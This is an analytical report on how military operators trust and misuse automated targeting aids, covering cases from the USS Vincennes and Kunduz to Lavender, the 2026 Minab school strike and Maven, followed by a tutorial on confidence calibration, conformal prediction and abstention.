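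Among those who read the warning, the busy participants trusted the software no more than the others did, yet accepted far more of its advice. Daly concludes that a heavy workload weakens the connection between trust and use. His evidence is suggestive but not strong. A direct test of whether workload had more effect after the warning, calculated from his figures, falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). None of the participants was a trained weapons director, the job they were simulating, and the software was much simpler than current AI.

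If the effect is real, it makes lost communications more dangerous. Operators who lose a link have to do by hand what the network did, so their workload rises. They also lose the colleagues and other sensors they would have used to check the system's output. The system may be their only remaining source, and they may follow it more often even though they trust it less. Daly increased workload but did not cut any links, so a proper test would have to disconnect operators and record how often they follow right and wrong advice.

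### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship destroyed a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The strike involved no AI, but the official inquiry describes in detail how equipment failures removed one check after another while leaving the crew able to fire. US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* reports at least 30 people killed and 37 injured. MSF later raised the death toll to 42.

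MSF had given US officials the correct coordinates, and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew did not have access to the list. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, without the usual briefing or current mission materials.

That was not unusual, because headquarters could normally send the rest during the flight. This time the aircraft's satellite link failed. *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a US military briefing on the strike, reports that the crew lost data transfer, text chat, and the live video their commanders would have watched. The controller directing the aircraft from the ground could not see what the crew were looking at either, because his video receiver didn't work.

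The crew still had a voice radio, and the controller used it to give them the correct coordinates of their target, a compound held by the Taliban. But a missile threat had forced the aircraft into a position where its sensors were less precise, and the coordinates led the crew to an empty field. They searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They asked whether this was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller told them it was.

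Neither he nor his commander could see the compound, and both relied on what their Afghan partners told them. The crew did not know this. They asked for confirmation several times and got it, but each answer rested on the same second-hand description, so the later answers added little to the first.

The crew then had a chance to correct the error. The aircraft moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate, and the same coordinates now led a crew member to another compound, the real target. When the crew asked for a description, the controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. This roughly matched the hospital, so they went back to watching it. The coordinates had misled them when the aircraft was badly placed, but were now the best evidence available. An operator who has seen a sensor fail needs to ask whether the conditions that caused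 the failure still apply.

Despite the broken link, the strike might have been prevented if the crew had read out the coordinates of the compound they were watching and headquarters had compared them with the no-strike list. The crew gave headquarters the location only seconds before they opened fire. The inquiry also found that the controller had violated the command's guidance by declaring nine people in the compound hostile, and that the attack was unauthorised. CENTCOM (2016) attributes the strike to human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment.

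The mistake took about half an hour to correct. The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began alerting US and other officials at about 2:19, but their message had to pass through several headquarters, and the firing didn't stop until about 2:38.

A modern targeting system that loses its link to the no-strike list could fail in the same way. If the software shows a warning beside protected sites and nothing beside the rest, an operator will read no warning as clearance. The screen should show that no check was made, much as the Canadian volunteers' map should have shown that a missing dot proved nothing.

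### Which remedies help?

The most obvious remedy is to show the age and source of the data behind each output. In the 100-report example, that information alone reduced the expected loss by 30 or 40 per cent. Real users may not benefit as much. In the Canadian experiment, a general notice that the map was 10 seconds old did not help. A display would probably work better if it did the arithmetic for the user by drawing a circle around each friendly soldier that grew until the next report. Designers would need to test this, because a map full of growing circles could hide important information.

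#### Uncertainty that grows with age

Software can lower a stated probability as the data age. Suppose a detector was correctly 99 per cent sure of a launcher when the sensor saw it, and launchers of this kind stay in one place for 30 minutes on average. If a launcher is equally likely to leave at any moment, the probability that it is still there after *t* minutes is

0.99 × e^(−*t*/30).

This falls below a threshold of 0.95 after about 74 seconds. For a building whose use changes once in ten years on average, the same fall takes about five months. A single rule for all targets, such as ignoring data more than a day old, would be much too lax for the launcher and stricter than the calculation requires for the building, though the legal duty to verify applies to both. Estimating how long targets stay in place is hard, especially when the enemy knows that someone is watching.

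#### Processing data near the sensor

Mayer notes that algorithms on board a drone can do a first analysis of its sensor data, which reduces the communications capacity it needs. On a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, a one-megabyte picture takes more than 13 minutes to send, while a 200-byte text report takes less than a fifth of a second. But the text report gives the operator only a label, with no picture to check it against. A 20-kilobyte image cropped to the object would take 16 seconds to send and would let the operator check the label.

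Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia have built drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of the flight if jamming cuts the link. This avoids losing the drone, but without the link the operator can no longer check the target or call off the attack.

Storing reference data on board is a simpler form of the same remedy. CENTCOM reports that after Kunduz, US forces in Afghanistan began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off so that crews would depend less on communications in flight. But a stored copy will not include a clinic that opened after the last update, so it needs a visible date as much as any other source.

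#### Withholding advice

A system could also stop giving advice when its data are too old, with an age limit that depends on the action. A stale report that is right 70 per cent of the time is not reliable enough for a strike that requires 95 per cent confidence, but it is more than enough for a ship's crew who would fire at a possible missile at 5 per cent. Software that withheld every stale report would protect civilians from mistaken strikes but leave the crew exposed to missiles. It could instead withhold the strike recommendation, keep the object on the map, and mark it as needing a new observation. It should never remove the object without telling the operator, who would assume the area was safe.

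#### Working without the network

The Kunduz inquiry recommended that units prepare primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication for each operation. *Lessons Learned Vignette* adds that crews need a firm grasp of basic procedures that don't depend on technology, and suggests that better training and awareness could have changed the outcome despite the equipment failures.

Backup links help only if they don't fail for the same reasons as the main link. The same jamming may disable both a satellite telephone and a satellite data link. Units also have to practise with the links cut and with false data, or operators will first meet these conditions in combat.

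Manual procedures take time and people. A staff that tries to keep up its usual pace without the network will have a heavy workload, and Daly's participants accepted advice they distrusted under those conditions. Daly suggests adding personnel when the data are in doubt. If no one is available, the commander can slow decisions down, at least for targets that are not about to fire or escape. Some manual checks take very little time. At Kunduz, the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before they fired, and reading its coordinates over the radio would have taken a few seconds.

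## What have failures in combat shown about trust in these systems?

Two older air-defence accidents still give the clearest evidence of how crews handle automated advice in combat, because both had public inquiries. Strikes that involve AI rarely get a published inquiry like the one the US military released within seven months of the Kunduz strike. In both accidents, a machine showed the crew an aircraft and people had to decide whether to fire, though neither system learned from data as modern AI does.

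The table compares these accidents with three later cases. The evidence for the later cases comes partly from anonymous sources, and the Israeli military disputes the account of Lavender. People studied all five because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases can show how trust fails but not how often.

| Case | What the system reported | What data it had | What operators could check | What operators did |
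|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Accurate radar and transponder data | Altitude, on a small screen | Fired at what they took for a diving fighter |
| Patriot battery, 2003 | A missile heading for the battery | A real track, but no reply to identification queries | Very little in about a minute | Fired |
| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | A vehicle near a raid | Aerial surveillance | Not public | Called in an attack |
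| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | People who probably belonged to armed groups | Surveillance data | Disputed | Approved names in about 20 seconds, according to officers |
| Minab school, 2026 | A site recommended for attack, according to Bloomberg's sources | A record years out of date | Newer imagery, the school's website | Struck it |

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and collected identification codes from their transponders. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry (1988) found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code, while several of the crew remembered it descending and speeding up towards them.

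The airliner first appeared in Aegis as unknown and presumed hostile because it had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Aegis held the readings that could have corrected this, but one sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment set to the airfield, where it picked up a different aircraft on the ground. Others then interpreted new readings to fit an F-14. Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

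The crew's ways of checking were awkward. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read numbers off a small screen and compare them over time to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The airline timetable was a poor guide because the flight had left 27 minutes late. An officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats.

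Nobody aboard the USS Vincennes seems to have judged Aegis unreliable. The failure was closer to a misreading of its data, although people often describe it as a refusal to believe a good machine. More trust in the system would not have saved the airliner unless it had also led someone to recheck the altitude. A simple arrow showing that the plane was climbing might have helped more.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

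Fifteen years later, a US crew did accept its system's output. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

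The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary on the Tornado, ZG710 (2004), describes a battery whose communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links theirs lacked. The inquiry found that the crew therefore did not have the widest possible picture of the airspace around them.

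The missing equipment was only one factor. The software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles because it had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning the airmen. The battery had trained mainly on generic threats, rather than on those Iraq posed or on recognising false alarms. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado changed course.

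A crew who believe a missile is about to hit them have good reason to fire even if the probability that the target is a missile is low, but that probability was much lower than it appeared on the screen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, compared nine enemy missile attacks with some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. When friendly aircraft so outnumber missiles, a system with broad criteria for identifying missiles will sooner or later mistake one of those aircraft for a missile. The board also reported that the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to the heavy missile attacks that its planners expected but Iraq never launched.

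An instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado. On the Vincennes it would have done nothing, or made matters worse.

### Lavender

In both accidents, recordings and a public inquiry let outsiders compare the system's output with what people did. For Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, outsiders have only competing descriptions.

Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described software that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and, early in the war that began in October 2023, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said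 he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli military has denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a database can contain a score, and officers in a hurry can reduce a required independent examination to a glance. The important disagreement is about the examination, which could hardly have found any errors if the officers' account is right. Nearly everyone the software marked, rightly or wrongly, would have been a man, so a reviewer who checks only that the target is a man will approve wrong names at almost the same rate as right ones, however conscientious the reviewer is.

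If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from the army's own sample and depends on what its staff counted as membership. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours.

The officers also said that the number of people marked as militants depended on where the army set the threshold. Commanders who set such a threshold are choosing how many wrong names to accept. An officer lower in the chain of command may see the result as the machine's judgment, although the most important part of it was a superior's decision. A yes-or-no list also doesn't show which names barely met the threshold.

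### How much targeting did AI support in the Iran war?

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, expanded AI-assisted targeting. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to the peace research website Vision of Humanity. Klare cites a White House tally of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. An Airwars analysis cited in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* found that the United States and Israel together declared more targets hit in 100 hours than the US-led coalition against Islamic State had hit in its first six months.

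Woodcock and Dorsey cite a figure of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, which looks too high for US forces alone. Central Command's count was 5,500 targets on 11 March, the twelfth day, according to a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The 96-hour figure may include Israeli strikes, or count weapons rather than targets.

The number of these targets that came from AI is even less certain. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, but it links to a news story from 20 March, well before US forces had reached that total. "Supported" could also mean anything from proposing a target to showing it on a map. Newswav reports that the United States may not record whether AI contributed to a particular strike. If it does not, even the Pentagon could not tell whether AI-proposed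 targets are wrong more or less often than others.

At this volume, even an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 13 wrong targets.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an early US investigation had found American forces responsible. The US government has not formally accepted blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

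#### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show a fence between them by 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked on the asphalt. The play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

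The US target record did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. The database listed the school as a military target, and officers at Central Command used DIA data to produce coordinates for the strike. One person told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory.

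At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The information never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

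The Decoder also reports that the imagery was seven years old, but its age is only part of the explanation, because pictures from about 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrances and the playground. The analyst who raised the alarm that year had presumably seen something similar. An age limit on imagery would have forced a new look, but carefully comparing the old pictures with older ones might have been enough.

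#### The checks that could have caught it

The military had several procedures for catching such an error. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. One former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone did it. The Washington Post's sources thought that older targets might not have been rechecked because of the operation's pace and scale.

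*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes one more opportunity to catch the error. Reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images and find what has changed. But this means a reviewer has to notice an anomaly before asking for the tool that finds anomalies. In this case, an outdated picture of an apparent naval base gave reviewers little reason to ask.

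Cuts to civilian-protection staff did not involve AI, but they left fewer people whose job was to question targets and may have removed another safeguard. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) cites a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, who recalls that staff knew the no-strike lists were out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts then stopped the office's work on updating them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended the wider harm-reduction programme in 2025, months before the war.

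#### Human error or over-reliance on AI?

Officials who briefed The New York Times said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and called it a common, if sometimes devastating, human error. Staff can trust a bad record without an AI recommending it, as happened in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and US aircraft instead bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

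Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can compare more images than analysts can and a simple web search would have found the school. A former defence official told the Washington Post that the site had very likely been on a target list long before Maven. Even if an AI tool could have caught the error, that would not show how the AI in use affected the people who missed it.

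EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) later summarised what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site.

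According to CNN's sources, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the targeting platform repeatedly warned that the intelligence was out of date and needed re-verifying, but officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If both this and Bloomberg's account are right, the staff followed a wrong recommendation and rejected correct warnings from the same software. The Asser Institute's criticism of staff for failing to set up such warnings would then be misplaced, since the warnings worked and people overrode them.

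The officials may have been reckless, but much depends on how many warnings they saw. Suppose 2,000 entries on a target list carry a warning that the data is old, and 1 per cent of the buildings have changed use. A reviewer who checks them all will find nothing new 99 times in 100 and will learn to click past the warning, much as operators do after many false alarms. The 20 buildings that have changed use may include a school. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

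The dispute is partly about which failure to call the cause. Analysts and databases produced the wrong label before Maven existed. Maven then appears to have turned the label into a recommendation with coordinates and a priority, which could easily make an unchecked entry look like a new finding. People then approved the strike. The term "human error" accurately describes the first and last steps, but it also covers over-reliance on AI.

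The fact that a person made the final decision also settles little, because human approval is a useful check only if the person giving it had evidence besides the recommendation itself. Admiral Cooper said that humans would always decide what to shoot, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human did so at Minab. Bloomberg's report is consistent with that. But Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

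The claim of over-reliance has better support than it did in March because people involved in the review have now made it. But these sources are anonymous, and many of those who have spoken have interests to protect or grievances. Investigators could test the claim by using system logs to see which images staff opened, how long they spent on each target, and whether they checked targets from Maven less thoroughly than those nominated by analysts. Without that comparison, no one can distinguish trust in the software from haste or trust in the underlying database.

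#### An unpublished inquiry and differing death tolls

As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings or announced when it would. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

Counts of the dead differ, partly because the explosions left many bodies unidentifiable at first. Airwars (2026), which compiles records of civilian harm, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same two figures. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths the day after the strike and 168 soon afterwards, and a local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156 in April. Other reports that cite Iranian officials or state media give 175 or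 more.

The UN mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school. According to EconoTimes, the mission also found reasonable grounds to classify the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object.

#### What changed in Maven afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

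Adding public information may be the most useful change. A school's website is independent of the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, so it can expose an error there. Because the comparison is automatic, a reviewer also no longer has to suspect an error first.

But Maven still cannot correct the official database. An analyst can resolve a flag in Maven while the wrong entry remains in the database for other users and systems, which is roughly what happened to the 2019 note. If CNN's account is right, warnings were ignored in the Minab case, and adding more does little for people who have neither the time nor the authority to act on them. More flags could even make matters worse if some staff start to treat a target with no flag as verified. The military has published nothing that shows whether analysts now catch more errors.

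### Early use of Maven in Somalia and Syria

While Minab was one strike, Shabibi's November 2026 analysis looked for a pattern across many. Airwars published the analysis, and The Intercept ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The analysis also describes an attack in Syria that raises a different problem of trust.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat said two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that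 it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the attack was wrong even though the software correctly detected a vehicle, because the detection did not show who was inside. A developer scoring the software would count this detection as a success. A commander in the middle of a raid may take the same alert as a sign of danger, particularly when the software has just found something that people overlooked. What else the commander knew is not public, so it is unclear how much weight he gave the alert.

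#### Did AI raise civilian deaths in Somalia?

Maven reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures. Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
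| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

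The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. The rounded rates correspond to about 9 strikes before and 31 after. With numbers this small, a difference in rates at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed. The total number of strikes clearly rose, and one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster.

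Either of two policy changes could also have increased the number of strikes and the harm each one caused, with or without AI. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The general who then led US special operations in Africa told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

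The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused the deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, is sound. AI may still have reduced harm, since looser rules could have hidden the improvement. But anyone who says that the software made strikes more precise needs evidence other than these figures.

Manson reports that the early models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. She does not report rates this low in Somalia, where much of their training footage came from. A Maven official described Somalia to her as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". Those risks were to the operation, and a Somali family whose vehicle was mistaken for a target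 faced the same danger as a family anywhere else. A command that ignores the danger to civilians will accept an unproven system too easily.

Airwars' records would allow a better test. The "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules, so researchers could split the four years at March 2017 as well as at December. If strikes and deaths jumped in the spring and then levelled off, the rule change would be the more likely cause. A second jump in the winter would suggest that Maven contributed, especially if a comparable conflict without it showed no similar rise. Researchers would still need to know which strikes had used the software, which the Pentagon rarely discloses.

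## When can an operator believe the system's stated confidence?

If Lavender's lists had included a probability beside each name, Israeli officers could have seen which names barely met the army's threshold, and a commander could have compared each probability with the minimum he required before acting. But this comparison is sound only if outputs marked 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

Confidence calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often it is right. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p*, a share *p* of the outputs it marks with *p* are right.

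Calibration is different from accuracy. A detector that is right 60 per cent of the time and displays 0.6 beside every label is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time and always displays 0.999 is more accurate but poorly calibrated, because its user will expect one error in 1,000 outputs when there will be about 50.

A system's calibration differs from the operator's calibrated trust in it. An analyst who has learned that the system is right about 75% of the time when it displays 0.9 has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated system. Conversely, an analyst may ignore a well-calibrated system's confidence numbers because an earlier product's were worthless.

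### Measuring calibration

Evaluators usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort outputs into bins by stated confidence, then plot the share of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average stated confidence. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

Suppose a detector marks 500 objects as launchers, and people later establish which ones were.

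| Stated confidence | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each bin. With n_b detections in bin *b* and *N* in all, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy − stated confidence|.

Here that comes to (200/500) × 0.15 + (300/500) × 0, or 0.06. A vendor could report this as a small error, but people act on the high-confidence bin, where the gap is 0.15. A commander who considers a wrongful strike four times as bad as a missed target would set a threshold of 0.8. He would therefore strike all 200 objects marked 0.9, expecting 20 mistakes but making 50. If each missed target counts as a loss of 1, his total loss is 200, compared with 150 if he had struck none of them.

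The choice of bins also affects the measured error. If 210 of the 300 less certain detections had been right, the system would have been underconfident on them by 0.10 and the ECE would have been 0.12. An evaluator who put all 500 detections in one bin would then have found no error, because average confidence and accuracy would both have been 0.72. Very small bins give imprecise estimates. With 15 right out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.51 to 0.91, so an evaluator could not rule out that a displayed confidence of 0.9 was correct.

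The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the detection was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. The detector above scores 0.228. Correcting its 0.9s to 0.75 would lower the score to 0.219.

Suppose a detector displayed 0.66, the overall share of correct detections, beside every object. Its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.224, both better than the original detector's, but the operator could not use its confidence to choose between objects. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems that only repeat the base rate. A buyer therefore needs to know the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in the bins that people will act on, and how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

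*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of finding people in infrared images, explains that an object detector's confidence depends on how well it has placed the box as well as on what is inside. A low score could therefore mean that either the label or the position is uncertain. Detectors also assign no probability to objects they never mark, so even a perfect reliability diagram for the alerts does not show how many launchers were missed.

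### Three ways to make confidence more useful

#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's stated confidence after training. A classifier produces raw scores and converts them into probabilities. Before the conversion, the developer divides every raw score by a single number *T*, the temperature. A *T* above 1 moves the probabilities away from the extremes, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards the extremes. To find *T*, the developer takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and picks the value that makes the correct answers most probable overall.

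For a yes-or-no label, the raw score is the logarithm of the odds. Fitting *T* to the 500 detections gives about 1.9, which changes the displayed confidence of 0.9 to 0.76 and the displayed 0.6 to 0.55. This nearly closes the dangerous gap in the 0.9 group, but the 0.6 group, which was correct before, is now too low, because a single *T* can't make the different corrections the two groups need. The ECE falls from 0.06 to about 0.03.

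The method does not change which labels the system chooses, so it cannot correct a wrong label. It also provides no formal guarantee, only the best fit that a single number can give on examples like those the developer used.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set will contain the true label at least as often as the developer specifies, for example 90 per cent of the time.

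1. The developer sets aside 99 labelled images that the model did not train on.
2. For each image, the developer computes a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, the software lists every label whose own score would be 0.7 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

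If the model gives "launcher" 0.55, "bus" 0.35 and "lorry" 0.10, the operator sees "launcher or bus" and knows that another look is needed.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a bad model produces longer lists. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its strangeness score is equally likely to take any place among the 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90.

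The promise applies only to the average over all sets, though, so an operator can easily misread it when a set contains one label. Suppose a detector chooses between "military" and "civilian" for 100 vehicles. For 60 of them the set contains both labels, so it always includes the correct one. For the other 40 it contains one label, which is right for 30 of them. Coverage is 90 per cent, as promised, but the single labels, the only ones anyone would strike on, are right 75 per cent of the time.

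Coverage can also be low for rare objects even when it is high overall. If prediction sets contain the true label for 95 per cent of 900 lorries but only 45 per cent of 100 ambulances, overall coverage is still 90 per cent. Developers can address this by running the procedure separately for each class, if they have enough pictures of ambulances.

#### Abstention

A system abstains when its confidence falls below a cut-off and it passes the case to a person instead of giving a label. With a cut-off of 0.8, the detector in the example would label 200 objects and hand over 300. Those labels would be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent if it labelled all 500. Developers can use test data to choose a cut-off that keeps errors among the labelled cases below a limit.

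Abstention can work even when the system's confidence scores are not calibrated. The scores may all be too high, provided that wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. However, analysts must examine the objects on which the system abstains, and a staff with no one free to examine 300 of them will feel pressure to lower the confidence cut-off.

### What happens when the conditions change

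All three methods learn from past examples how scores relate to accuracy, then assume that the relation still holds. It may not hold in new terrain, which puts unfamiliar backgrounds behind familiar objects, or with a replacement camera, which changes the texture of the whole image. It may also fail when bad weather removes information or when an enemy chooses what the sensor will see.

Lehmann and colleagues measured the effect on 16 image models, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures. They kept each model fixed, trained a small classifier on top of it, and tested it on clean images and on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of labelled scenes.

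| Condition | Third level | Fifth level |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Cloud and shadow | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The fall in accuracy is partly unavoidable, because cloud covers the entire image at the highest level. But almost every model became overconfident, when a well-calibrated model would have reported lower confidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04 on clean images, while under the heaviest cloud the models' ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

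A buyer could not have avoided this by choosing the model with the best calibration on clean images, because the models' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). The literature would have been little help either, since none of 152 papers on models of this kind reported a calibration measure.

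The models pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, which a military customer would probably prefer, grew more overconfident than general models did. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this pretraining rewards a model for ignoring disturbances, so its confidence hardly changes as the image gets worse. Their evidence for this is only correlational. The study also used synthetic corruptions and tested scene classification, not vehicle detection, so the exact figures will not carry over to a targeting system.

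Temperature scaling, with *T* fitted on 400 clean images as a developer would have to do before deployment, could not counteract the loss of calibration. It can even do harm. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from one collection and applied them to another. Effects on expected calibration error (ECE) were mixed, but confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings tested. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so they raised confidence in every prediction, including the wrong ones.

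*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a newer variant that sets the correction according to where an output's confidence ranks among the model's other scores. It reports lower calibration error even under severe changes, provided that the order of the scores stays roughly the same. That is a large assumption in bad weather. When Lehmann and colleagues tested abstention under the heaviest cloud, the models were still confident enough to answer nearly every case, with an average accuracy of 0.15, so the confidence cut-off removed few of the errors.

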